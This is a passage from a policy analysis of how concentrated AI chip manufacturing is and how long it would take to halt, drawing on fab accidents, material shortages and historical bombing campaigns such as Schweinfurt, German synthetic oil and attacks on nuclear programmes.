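|---|---|---|
| Fire in one Taiwanese fab | Arizona keeps working | Arizona keeps working |
| Taiwan cut off from the world | Arizona makes 4-nanometre dies, with little packaging available | Arizona can finish accelerators if memory and substrates arrive |
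| ASML stops supplying parts and service | Output falls gradually | Output falls gradually |
| A legal order that closes all of TSMC | Arizona stops | Arizona stops |

Plants with another owner would help if TSMC had to close. Samsung and Intel could keep making chips, although accelerator designers would need years to move their products. But a plant with a new name could still depend on TSMC. The Terafab talks are an example, since Wei wants TSMC to run any factory it uses.

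### China's separate industry

Stopping all the plants that serve Nvidia and its American rivals would not stop AI chip production in China. Export controls have cut Chinese companies off from EUV machines and most foreign HBM, which gives them a strong reason to build their own supply chain. Huawei is China's leading accelerator designer, and SMIC is the main manufacturer.

*Fab Tracker October 2025* lists SMIC as supplying 7- and 5-nanometre chips to Chinese companies. Without EUV machines, SMIC presumably reaches the 5-nanometre density by printing the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for faults. This also makes the Chinese industry harder for an inspector to define, because manufacturers use the same general kind of machine, immersion lithography, for ordinary chips at 40 nanometres and below, and China has a great many plants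 making those.

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many accelerators it makes, so a comparison with the rest of the world has to start from capacity. China can process about 170,000 12-inch wafers a month in all its logic fabs below 20 nanometres. In 2025 the big American designers needed 11% of TSMC's capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nanometres, which is about 33,000 wafers a month if TSMC could process about 300,000 at the end of that year. A fifth of China's capacity would match that in wafers, but the chips would be slower and fewer of them would work. Much of China's capacity also makes older generations that are unsuitable for strong accelerators.

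Memory probably caps China's output at a lower number. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, enough for about 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. By comparison, the big American designers' share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025, about 56,000 wafers a month, would make about 10 million accelerators a year if each wafer held 15.

Chinese firms could therefore have built less than a tenth as many accelerators in 2026 from that shipment, even if they had saved all of it until then. The true number could be higher, because some companies may have other imported or Chinese-made HBM. It could also be lower, because they have probably used part of the stock already. The estimate leaves out quality differences, which would widen the gap in total computing power.

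China's memory makers are trying to remove this limit. *Fab Tracker February 2026* reports that the Chinese company YMTC plans to use half of a new fab in Wuhan to make DRAM for HBM, starting in 2027. CXMT is increasing output at its second fab in Hefei and planned to install machines in Shanghai in the second half of 2026, for production in 2027. Stacking the chips and getting customers to approve them could take much longer, as SK Hynix's delays with HBM4 suggest.

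Lithography is likely to take longer still. Chinese engineers are working on their own EUV machine, but a prototype that can print a pattern needs much more development before a fab can run it day and night. Like any rival to ASML, they need their own mirrors and lasers, and then enough machines to fill a production line. Until then, SMIC can make more chips on older machines, but each improvement in density will cost more.

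The pipeline doesn't suggest that China is about to overtake its rivals in advanced logic. If companies finished every project in the OECD data, South Korea would overtake China, which is now third. This implies that China would add less than 0.26 million wafer starts and end with less than 13% of world capacity. However, the OECD probably undercounts China's planned capacity, as it does its existing capacity.

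China's chip industry matters more to a worldwide halt in AI chip production than its size suggests. A complete halt at the logic stage would require closing SMIC, Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC, which would involve four governments, or five if Rapidus succeeds. The Chinese government could close SMIC with an order, but an outside coalition, such as a group of American allies bound by treaty, could not do so without Beijing's consent or some form of coercion. A treaty that includes China, such as the one MIRI proposes, avoids this problem.

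### How long the industry will stay concentrated

Some researchers think governments have limited time to use the concentration of chip-making. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI chips. One is an on-chip meter that counts an accelerator's calculations, which would help inspectors check whether a country was keeping to a limit on training. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

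Engineers would take 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and enough of the new chips would come into use about four years later, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari argues that the industry will stay concentrated enough for governments to impose the mechanisms for only about that period.

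The construction records support part of that claim. TSMC's latest Arizona fab could open in 2031, and by then the industry should have many more leading-edge plants in more countries. But a chip meter mainly requires the cooperation of chip designers and manufacturers, and a new TSMC fab in Arizona adds no new designer or manufacturer. If TSMC could build the meter into chips in Taiwan, it could do the same in Arizona. Chinese production is a more serious problem for Ansari's timetable, because accelerators from SMIC would have meters only if Beijing agreed. Another difficulty is that replacing unmetered chips would take years, however few manufacturers there are.

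The case that ownership will stay narrow is strong. Branwen's argument about the cost of fabs still applies, and TSMC's accounts give it some new support. Its foreign fabs cost more to run and will lower its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026 and by three or four in later years. TSMC can absorb that because its gross margin is about 66%. A newcomer would face similar or higher costs without profits from Taiwanese fabs to cover them. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC is also using its lead more openly in negotiations. Wei told investors that the company did not intend to leave business to others.

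A new entrant would have to grow very large to reduce concentration much. If TSMC has 80% of leading-edge capacity and Samsung and Intel have 10% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 6,600, equivalent to 1.5 equal-sized firms. If Rapidus then took 5% of the market, drawn proportionally from all three, the HHI would fall to about 5,980, or 1.7 firms.

Forecasts differ on whether chip production will spread to more countries. Varadarajan and colleagues predicted in 2024 that leading-edge production would spread from Taiwan and South Korea to the United States, Europe and Japan by 2032. They expected the American share of all chip capacity to rise from 10% to 14% with government support, and to fall to 8% without it. The report came from the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, which wanted that support to continue. The OECD notes that most new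 investment is going to the economies that already lead, and concludes that the present concentration may persist.

The two forecasts are compatible, because a country can gain fabs without gaining a new company to run them. Through the early 2030s, the industry will most likely have more plants in more countries but nearly the same owners, alongside a smaller Chinese industry. Construction records are of little help in forecasting later years, because a company that wanted to open a fab in 2033 might not announce it until 2028. A sustained shortage could also bring in new owners, because customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC have a reason to pay for an alternative.

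## Earthquakes, fires and shortages: what happened when chip plants stopped

A new fab takes about five years to build, but a damaged one can restart much sooner. Accidents are the best public evidence of how much sooner. Economists call them natural experiments because they happen whether or not business is good, so a fall in output after an earthquake probably comes from the damage rather than weak demand.

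### Two earthquakes in Taiwan

Taiwan's largest earthquake in 25 years, at magnitude 7.2, struck on 3 April 2024. At the time, TSMC made all its leading-edge chips in Taiwan. According to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The company found no structural damage and no damage to its critical machines, including those for EUV lithography.

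Those figures imply that TSMC lost at most roughly 29 hours of full production, or 1.3% of a quarter, assuming no machine ran for the first ten hours and 30% stayed idle for the next 62. It also scrapped some wafers that were in production, which made the total loss somewhat larger. TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter and forecast revenue of $19.6 billion to $20.4 billion. TSMC (2024) then reported $20.8 billion.

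A magnitude 6.4 earthquake followed on 21 January 2025, with several strong aftershocks. TSMC (2025) again found no structural damage but scrapped more wafers. It estimated its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), compared with NT$3 billion for the April 2024 earthquake. The company warned that revenue would be near the low end of its $25 billion to $25.8 billion forecast, but it took in $25.53 billion, slightly above the midpoint (TSMC, 2025).

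TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but a long stoppage would have shown up in its revenue. The loss in the worse of the two quarters was about 0.6% of sales. A stronger earthquake closer to the fabs could do much more damage, so these two cases mainly show that TSMC restarts quickly when its machines survive.

### Fires, a winter storm and power failures

Repairs take months when a plant has to replace machines. On 19 March 2021 a fire damaged a Renesas production line in Japan. Renesas makes microcontrollers, the small processors that control a car's engine, steering and windows. It had about 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers, according to Reuters' *Japanese carmakers assess impact of fire at Renesas chip plant*. Renesas first counted 11 damaged machines, then 23, and expected a full recovery to take 100 to 120 days, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

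The line restarted 29 days after the fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) says production returned to its previous level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, and that shipments would follow around the third week of July. The same plant had closed for three months after Japan's 2011 earthquake.

Japan's government asked equipment makers at home and abroad to send Renesas machines and parts, and asked Taiwanese manufacturers to make substitute chips. TSMC agreed to take on some of the orders, FTV News reported. TrendForce estimated that other manufacturers could make about two-thirds of Renesas's technologies but had little spare capacity during that year's worldwide chip shortage, according to Evertiq. BBC's *Factory blaze adds to computer chip supply crisis* reported that Renesas also had about a month's stock of chips. The company expected the gap in supply to affect carmakers for six weeks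 to two months, much less than the time the repairs took.

A month earlier, a winter storm had cut off electricity, gas and water across Texas. Samsung's plant there had nearly 5% of the world's capacity for making chips to order on 12-inch wafers, according to TrendForce's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung's Texas-Based Line S2 Fab*. Data Center Dynamics reported that the plant took more than a month to return to full capacity, and that the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung $270 million to $360 million. The Dutch chipmaker NXP (2021) lost about a month of wafer production at its two Texas plants. Staff could return after 12 days, so the repairs and restart took longer than the outage.

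Memory makers have had the largest losses. In December 2010 a power failure stopped a Toshiba plant in Japan that made NAND flash memory. The plant was running almost normally two days later, but Toshiba had lost many partly made chips. TrendForce (2010) reported that Toshiba's shipments could fall by up to 20% in January and February, and world supply for the quarter by up to 5%. IEEE Spectrum, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the world loss at 7.5% through February.

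The two estimates agree once you account for the different periods they cover. Toshiba had 35.4% of the market, so a 20% cut in its shipments would remove about 7% of world supply for two months. Spread over three months, that is just under 5%. Before any shipment was late, customers began restocking, and contract prices for the main type of flash memory rose by 3% to 11% within days.

A second power failure, in June 2019, hit flash memory plants in Japan that Toshiba's memory business ran jointly with the American company Western Digital. The site made about 35% of the world's flash memory by revenue (Shilov, 2019, *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*). Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of memory, roughly half its supply for a quarter. Nearly all the equipment was back to normal by the end of July, about six weeks after the outage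 (Shilov, 2019, *Western Digital*).

Estimates of the worldwide loss ranged from 16% of a quarter's output, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, to 25%, in Blocks and Files. The lower estimate fits the other figures better, because losing half of a 35% share for a quarter removes about 17% of that quarter's output. Flash makers had large stocks when the outage began, which softened the effect on buyers, but TechPowerUp reported that the outage had caused contract prices to rebound by the end of the year.

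The accident closest to the top of the AI supply chain was a fire on 3 January 2022 at ASML's Berlin factory, which makes parts for the company's lithography machines. Two weeks later ASML told investors that it expected no significant effect on machine output that year. The fire burned about 200 of the site's 32,000 square metres, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole factory were lost.

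If a Renesas-sized stoppage completely shut one of TSMC's about six to eight 3-nanometre fabs for 97 days, TSMC would lose 3% to 4% of a year's 3-nanometre wafers. AI companies could make up some of that loss by outbidding phone makers. But if TSMC had approved only that fab to make Rubin's logic die, all production of the die would stop until another fab qualified.

### When a material runs out

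Chip plants also depend on gases, chemicals and minerals, some of which come from very few places. Shortages of these materials have usually been less severe than people feared.

In July 1993 an explosion and fire at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in packaging memory chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a newspaper report from the time that put the factory's share at 60% and a later analyst who put it above 90%. Speculators rushed to buy memory, and within four weeks the average price of a megabyte for immediate delivery rose from $39 to $89. Large computer makers with long-term contracts paid $55 on average, up from $37 in May. The industry found abundant alternatives to the resin within a week. According to the analyst, a memory shortage was already developing before the fire and lasted until the end of 1995 for other reasons.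 Much of the price rise therefore came from anxious buying, not a lack of resin.

Something similar happened with neon. Two Ukrainian companies made roughly half the world's neon for chip-making, and both stopped production after Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices rose steeply, but chip plants kept running on stockpiles and neon from elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that South Korea then found more suppliers and began making its own.

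A shorter disruption came in September 2024, when Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in North Carolina that supply most of the world's high-purity quartz. Wafer makers need this quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon. One of the two mining companies restarted within about two weeks, and wafer makers used their stocks in the meantime.

The helium shortage of 2026 is the best test so far, because by early November it had lasted more than eight months. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no other gas does this at a reasonable cost. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until Iranian strikes stopped its production at the end of February, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz then blocked exports. Taiwan looked badly exposed because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao,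 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the loss would affect fabs within weeks, and estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply.

Ten weeks into the Iran war, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist who had heard of no plant closing, although about 30% of the helium supply was still missing. One small American chipmaker said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

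Chipmakers got through for several reasons:

- **Stocks.** TSMC held more than two months' supply in March, and the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond had one to two quarters' worth, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026).
- **Recycling.** TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, Hutcheson reports, so it has to buy only a fifth to a tenth as much as a plant that recovers none.
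- **Other suppliers.** By July the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.
- **Money.** Chipmakers can pay almost any price for a gas that makes up a tiny part of their costs. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin.

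Being able to pay probably matters most in a long shortage. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, report that chip companies use about a quarter of all helium. The 70% of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed, and they could outbid most other users for it. Private storage caverns also held more than the chip industry uses in a year, which helped because the American government had finished selling its own helium reserve in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

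S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) forecasts that a longer helium shortage would push scarce manufacturing capacity towards the most profitable chips but not stop production. AI accelerators are among the most profitable chips, so their makers would probably be the last to go short.

### Parts that only one supplier can make

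Chipmakers can replace helium from Qatar with helium from Texas, but Nvidia cannot replace a logic die it designed for TSMC with one from Samsung. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), by the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, measures how much this kind of difference matters. They gathered data on major natural disasters in the United States over more than three decades and identified listed companies with a supplier in an affected county. They then compared those companies' sales with the sales of companies whose suppliers were unaffected.

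Sales growth at the customers of damaged suppliers fell by two to three percentage points. This is a large effect, since one supplier usually provides only a small part of what a company buys. The losses were concentrated among customers of suppliers that made specific inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged how specific a supplier's inputs were by whether its goods trade on open markets, how much it spends on research and how many patents it holds. The customers' other suppliers also sold less, although no disaster had hit them.

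TrendForce estimated that the Texas storm impaired only 1% to 2% of the world's capacity for making chips to order on 12-inch wafers. But the storm also delayed a Qualcomm radio chip for 5G phones, and TrendForce's *Impaired Shipment of Qualcomm 5G RFIC Expected to Lower 2Q21 Smartphone Production* (2021) forecast that phone production could fall by as much as 5% in the second quarter. TrendForce left its full-year forecast unchanged at 1.36 billion phones, so it expected manufacturers to catch up.

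By each of Barrot and Sauvagnat's measures, a leading-edge logic die is an extremely specific input. Their result about other suppliers applies too. If TSMC stopped, SK Hynix could go on making HBM, but accelerator designers would have no logic dies to attach it to. But an average over thousands of American companies can't predict the size of such a loss, because few of those companies depended on one supplier as completely as Nvidia depends on TSMC.

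### The Thai floods of 2011

The hard drive industry provides the strongest evidence against expecting a quick recovery. In October 2011, floods struck the part of Thailand that held about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but its other flooded plants were not due to restart until March 2012. Worldwide shipments took until September 2012 to recover, about 11 months after the floods.

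Prices took much longer to recover. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen tracked the cheapest drives on sale and, in 2012, forecast what they would cost if storage prices kept halving every year. The table converts those prices into gigabytes per dollar.

| Date | Gigabytes per dollar | Branwen's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011, before the floods | 29 | |
| March 2012 | 17 | |
| August 2012 | 20 | |
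| March 2013 | 22 | 27 |
| August 2013 | 23 | 40 |
| March 2014 | 30 | 54 |
| August 2014 | 33 | 79 |

A dollar bought as much storage in March 2014 as it had three years earlier. Prices recovered slightly faster for the backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in large numbers. It paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011, then as much as 6 cents, and 4 cents again in September 2013. Industry commentators had predicted a recovery within three months to a year.

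Branwen concludes that the floods set the industry back about two years, and that it never made up the lost ground. The size of the shortfall depends on the earlier trend used for comparison. Backblaze's storage costs fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, while halving every year would have cut them by 75%. At that slower pace, storage would have cost about 2 cents a gigabyte in September 2013, so the floods still appear to have delayed progress by roughly two years.

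The floods were probably not the only cause. Seagate and Western Digital were absorbing companies they had just bought, buyers were moving from PCs to tablets, and mergers left only three manufacturers, with less reason to cut prices. Years later, Backblaze's costs were still falling slowly, by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. Weaker competition might explain that slow decline, which a temporary shortage doesn't.

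If an accident cut the supply of accelerators, prices might stay high long after production recovered. For a developer trying to build a rival AI system, the number of chips on sale matters more than their price. In Thailand, supply recovered in less than a year. High prices would hurt small companies and poorer countries more than the largest developers.

### How long each recovery took

| Event | Share of world supply affected | Time until output was normal | What buyers faced |
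|---|---|---|---|
| Resin factory explosion, 1993 | 60% to over 90% of one resin | More than 4 months, but substitutes within a week | Memory prices for immediate delivery more than doubled |
| Toshiba flash memory, 2010 | Up to 35% | 2 days; shipments lower for 2 months | Up to 5% less supply for a quarter |
| Thai floods, 2011 | About 25% of hard drives | About 11 months | High prices for 2 to 3 years |
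| Toshiba and Western Digital flash memory, 2019 | About 35% | About 6 weeks | 16% to 25% less supply for a quarter |
| Texas storm, Samsung, 2021 | Nearly 5% of 12-inch made-to-order capacity | More than a month | Up to 5% fewer phones forecast for a quarter |
| Renesas fire, 2021 | Part of a firm with 30% of car microcontrollers | 97 days; shipments about 4 months | A gap of 6 to 8 weeks |
| ASML fire, 2022 | Part of a factory supplying the only EUV maker | Not published | No significant effect expected |
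| Neon, 2022 | About half | Other producers filled the gap | Steep price rises |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | Nearly all of TSMC's leading-edge output | 3 days | Almost nothing |
| Quartz mines, 2024 | Most high-purity quartz | Restart in about 2 weeks | Almost nothing |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2025 | Nearly all of TSMC's leading-edge output | Not published | Almost nothing |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% | Not recovered by early November | Higher prices, some rationing |

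How long repairs took had little to do with a plant's share of world supply and much more to do with the state of its machines. TSMC's earthquakes affected the largest share of the supply of an essential chip, yet the company recovered from the 2024 earthquake in three days.

Multiplying the share of output lost by how long the loss lasted gives the days of world production lost in each event. The 2019 outage removed between 15 and 23 days of flash production. The floods removed at most 84 days of hard drive production, assuming a quarter of the industry stood idle for all 11 months. Because developers could keep using their existing chips, stopping a rival from training a new AI system would probably take a loss of several hundred days, far more than any of these accidents caused.

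Most of these accidents struck one plant or one region and left most of the machines working. Repair crews could start as soon as the site was safe, and companies elsewhere helped. Renesas could turn to TSMC, which has no larger company to turn to itself. A fab that had to replace its EUV machines would have to join the queue at ASML. Other customers could give up their places, and governments might press them to, but that would be much harder if several fabs needed machines at once.

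Nobody was trying to prolong most of these stoppages either. The wars in Ukraine and Iran kept neon and helium off the market, but the fighting was far from the fabs and the belligerents had no reason to cut off every other supplier. An adversary trying to stop chip production could damage several sites at once and interfere with repairs, so recovery times from accidents are a very poor guide to how long a plant would take to restart under those conditions.

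## Wartime campaigns: what attacks on a few key factories achieved

After an accident, a plant can be repaired without interference, but in wars governments have attacked an enemy's most important factories and attacked them again when they reopened. The best evidence comes from the Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War. The American government sent the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of more than a thousand people, to collect German production records and question German officials. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987) reprints the team's summary report. Several governments have also attacked the few plants a rival needed for nuclear weapons, most recently in Iran.

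### The idea of a vital industry

The US Army Air Forces entered the European war believing that a few industries were the best targets in Germany's economy. Economists in London helped choose them. One recalls in *Waging Economic Warfare London* that the group's task was to develop criteria for choosing one set of targets over another.

Ball bearings seemed an ideal target. They let the moving parts of an engine or vehicle turn with little friction, and German aircraft makers alone used 2.4 million a month, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). The Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made nearly two-thirds of Germany's ball bearings according to the magazine, and about half according to the Survey. Its share was close to SK Hynix's share of HBM and well below TSMC's share of leading-edge logic.

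The Allied plan of June 1943 put the aircraft industry first and added bearings as a complementary target. The planners reasoned that if every aircraft needs a fixed number of bearings and nothing can replace them, a country that loses half its bearings can build only half as many aircraft. The rule that accelerator output equals the capacity of the scarcest stage also assumes fixed proportions.

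### Schweinfurt, 1943

American forces attacked Schweinfurt with 200 bombers on 17 August 1943 and lost 36 of them. The town's bearing production in September was 35% of its earlier level. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings before the raid, the country's bearing output had fallen by about a third.

The second raid, on 14 October, again damaged the plants severely, but German fighters attacked the bombers beyond the range of the American escorts. The Survey reports 62 bombers lost out of 228 and another 138 damaged. Air University History Office's *‘Black Thursday’* gives 60 shot down out of 291, plus 17 scrapped, and 600 crew killed or captured. The figure of 291 probably includes planes that set out but never reached the target. Germany lost about 38 fighters, and many of their pilots survived. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they stopped sending bombers that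 deep into Germany without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

Bearing production had returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944, despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the campaign had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

It gives several reasons. Germany had large stocks of bearings, and the raids damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them. The government appointed an official with unlimited priority for workers and materials, who spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Imports from Sweden also met about a tenth of Germany's needs until 1943, by some estimates.

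Stocks can cover a partial loss of production for a long time. If a country holds four months' supply of bearings and loses a third of its production, the stock fills the gap for a year, roughly how long the German bearing industry took to recover.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that arms production would have stopped within about four months if the Allies had kept attacking all the bearing plants at once. Speer had some motive to portray his own rescue of the industry as a narrow escape, but the Survey's evidence can't disprove his claim, because it covers only the campaign the Allies actually fought. John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, writes in *Bombs Away*, published in American Heritage, that despite heavy Allied losses the raids caused Germany no lasting difficulty.

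The two views differ mainly on how far engineers and managers could have gone on substituting. The American economist Mancur Olson thought they could have substituted much more. According to Naked Capitalism's *Economic Warfare*, Olson criticised planners who used models with fixed proportions, because a country under attack gives up less important production and moves the workers and machines to essential uses. The column *Free exchange* reports that the economic historians Mark Harrison and Stephen Broadberry have extended the argument to recent sanctions on Russia and American measures against China. Harrison and Broadberry call the idea of a strategic commodity an illusion.

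The attacks on German aircraft plants had much the same result. Deliveries of Germany's standard fighter fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, partly because the industry was moving into smaller plants and partly because of bad weather. In late February 1944 and the following weeks, the Allies hit every aircraft plant they knew of. Deliveries in March were higher than in January, and the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The Survey suspects that some of the later figures were inflated and that managers may have sacrificed quality and spare parts for numbers. Still, aircraft makers drew on a lot of unused capacity.

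### Synthetic oil, 1944

The campaign against German oil went very differently. Germany had little crude oil, so it made fuel from coal in 13 synthetic fuel plants, with a little more from three new ones. These plants were its only source of aviation gasoline. Today, about 13 TSMC fabs make most of the world's accelerators.

The attacks began in May 1944, and by July the Allies had hit every major plant.

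| Monthly output of the synthetic plants | Before the attacks | Low point, September 1944 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products (tons) | 316,000 | 17,000 | 95% |
| Aviation gasoline (tons) | 175,000 | 5,000 | 97% |

As it had for bearings, Germany appointed an official with overriding priority, who used as many as 350,000 people to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack, but the bombers came back whenever it recovered. They attacked it 22 times and dropped about 18,000 tons of bombs, one and a half times what the whole bearing industry received. Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

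Fuel was also harder to replace. Aircraft and tanks had no substitute for it, supplies had been tight throughout the war, and Germany used up its stocks in about six months. The fuel plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and their underground replacements were unfinished when the war ended. By early 1945, fuel shortages had immobilised 1,200 tanks that Germany had massed against the Soviet army.

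The damage spread to industries that depended on the oil plants. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000. Germany had given 54% of its nitrogen to farmers as fertiliser, so it cut their share to keep making explosives. That worked until about the end of 1944, when there was little left to take from farmers and explosives production fell too. AI chip designers could similarly make up for lost logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, until the loss became too large.

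A rubber plant at Hüls shows the difference between a single raid and repeated attacks. One raid in June 1943 closed it for a month, and it returned to full production after seven months. Its output fell again in the summer of 1944 because bombing of other plants cut off the gas it bought from them.

The Allies could repeat their attacks because they had defeated the German fighter force by the spring of 1944. Harrison concludes that economic warfare and combat usually reinforced rather than replaced each other. For example, Soviet troops cut off the supply of Romanian oil by occupying the country in August 1944. Harrison and Voth add that the German economy cracked only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected. German leaders never had the patience to do the same to Britain.

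### Norway and Iraq

Attacks on nuclear programmes aim more narrowly to deny an enemy one technology. In the Second World War, Germany controlled Europe's only large producer of heavy water, a plant in southern Norway. German physicists wanted this rare form of water for an experimental reactor. Norwegian saboteurs stopped production in February 1943, but it resumed within months. After an American air raid that November, the Germans gave up making heavy water there. Saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water to Germany.

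The attacks deprived Germany of its only large supply of heavy water, but their effect on a German bomb was probably small. German leaders had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, and their physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Nothing suggests that the attacks sped up the work.

Iraq is the more disputed case. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel claims that this set back Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by at least ten years, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*. The political scientist Dan Reiter thinks the raid caused no substantial delay and may have hastened the programme. He thinks the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt, and France would then have cut off the fuel.

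Iraq's response supports part of this. An analysis from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes the weapons effort before the raid as disorganised and more an aspiration than a working project. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes an official American investigation, which found that losing the reactor had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s. The journalist Bob Woodward puts the secret programme's staff at 5,000.

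In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also started a secret weapons programme. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

### Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging all three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran denies seeking a bomb. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, say Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think parts of the work continued.

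Estimates of the delay vary widely.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Early American assessment, June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Later American intelligence | Time needed to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |
| Israeli analysis, June 2026 | A delay of 3 to 5 years |

NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) gives the first estimate, along with the White House's reply that a report about it was "flat-out wrong". The second comes from the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, and the third from Ben-Yishai's *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026). The estimates may measure different things, since a country could make one bomb from uranium it already has much sooner than it could rebuild a whole enrichment industry.

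The American figure had not changed by May 2026, nearly a year after the raids, so it is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, rather than the time left until it has one. A second war, which began in February 2026, had not changed it either, partly because American strikes concentrated on conventional military targets.

The delay is so short because of Iran's remaining uranium. Inspectors can't account for about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) cites former security officials who say that Iran also kept the expertise to rebuild and advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that their deaths make it much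 less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

Outsiders also know less about Iran's enrichment programme than they did before the raids. Western governments complained that the IAEA had lost track of the enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first, and in November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring can't proceed while Iran faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

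It is too early to say whether the attacks have sped up Iran's programme. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may be strengthening Iran's own case for a weapon. A stronger desire for a bomb does not necessarily mean Iran will build one sooner, but in Iraq it led to a much larger programme.

### What lasting denial takes, and whether chipmaking fits

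The failed campaigns had different weaknesses, and the oil campaign avoided nearly all of them. Together, these campaigns suggest five conditions for stopping an industry for a long time.

| Condition | Bearings, 1943 | Synthetic oil, 1944 | Iran's enrichment | AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can keep the plants closed | No | Yes | Partly | Only some actors could |
| Existing stocks run out quickly | No | Yes | No | No, installed chips last for years |
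| Users have few substitutes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes at first, fewer limits later |
| Plants are hard to move or hide | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The owner can't start again elsewhere | No | Mostly | No | No |

Chip plants clearly meet the condition of being hard to move and hide. A modern fab is at least as hard to disperse as a synthetic oil plant, and Branwen doubted that anyone could build a competitive fab in secret.

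Substitutes are also scarce in the short run. Nvidia can't replace Rubin's logic die with a phone chip, and AI designers already take nearly all the HBM. But Olson's argument gets stronger with time. Within three to five years, designers could move to another manufacturer. Meanwhile, they could use older logic and ordinary memory to make weaker accelerators, which would cost more to run but which developers might accept if no other new chips were available.

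AI chips differ from oil because the accelerators already in data centres would keep working for years, while an air force burns its fuel. They are more like Iran's enriched uranium, because closing the plants leaves the most dangerous part of the stock in place.

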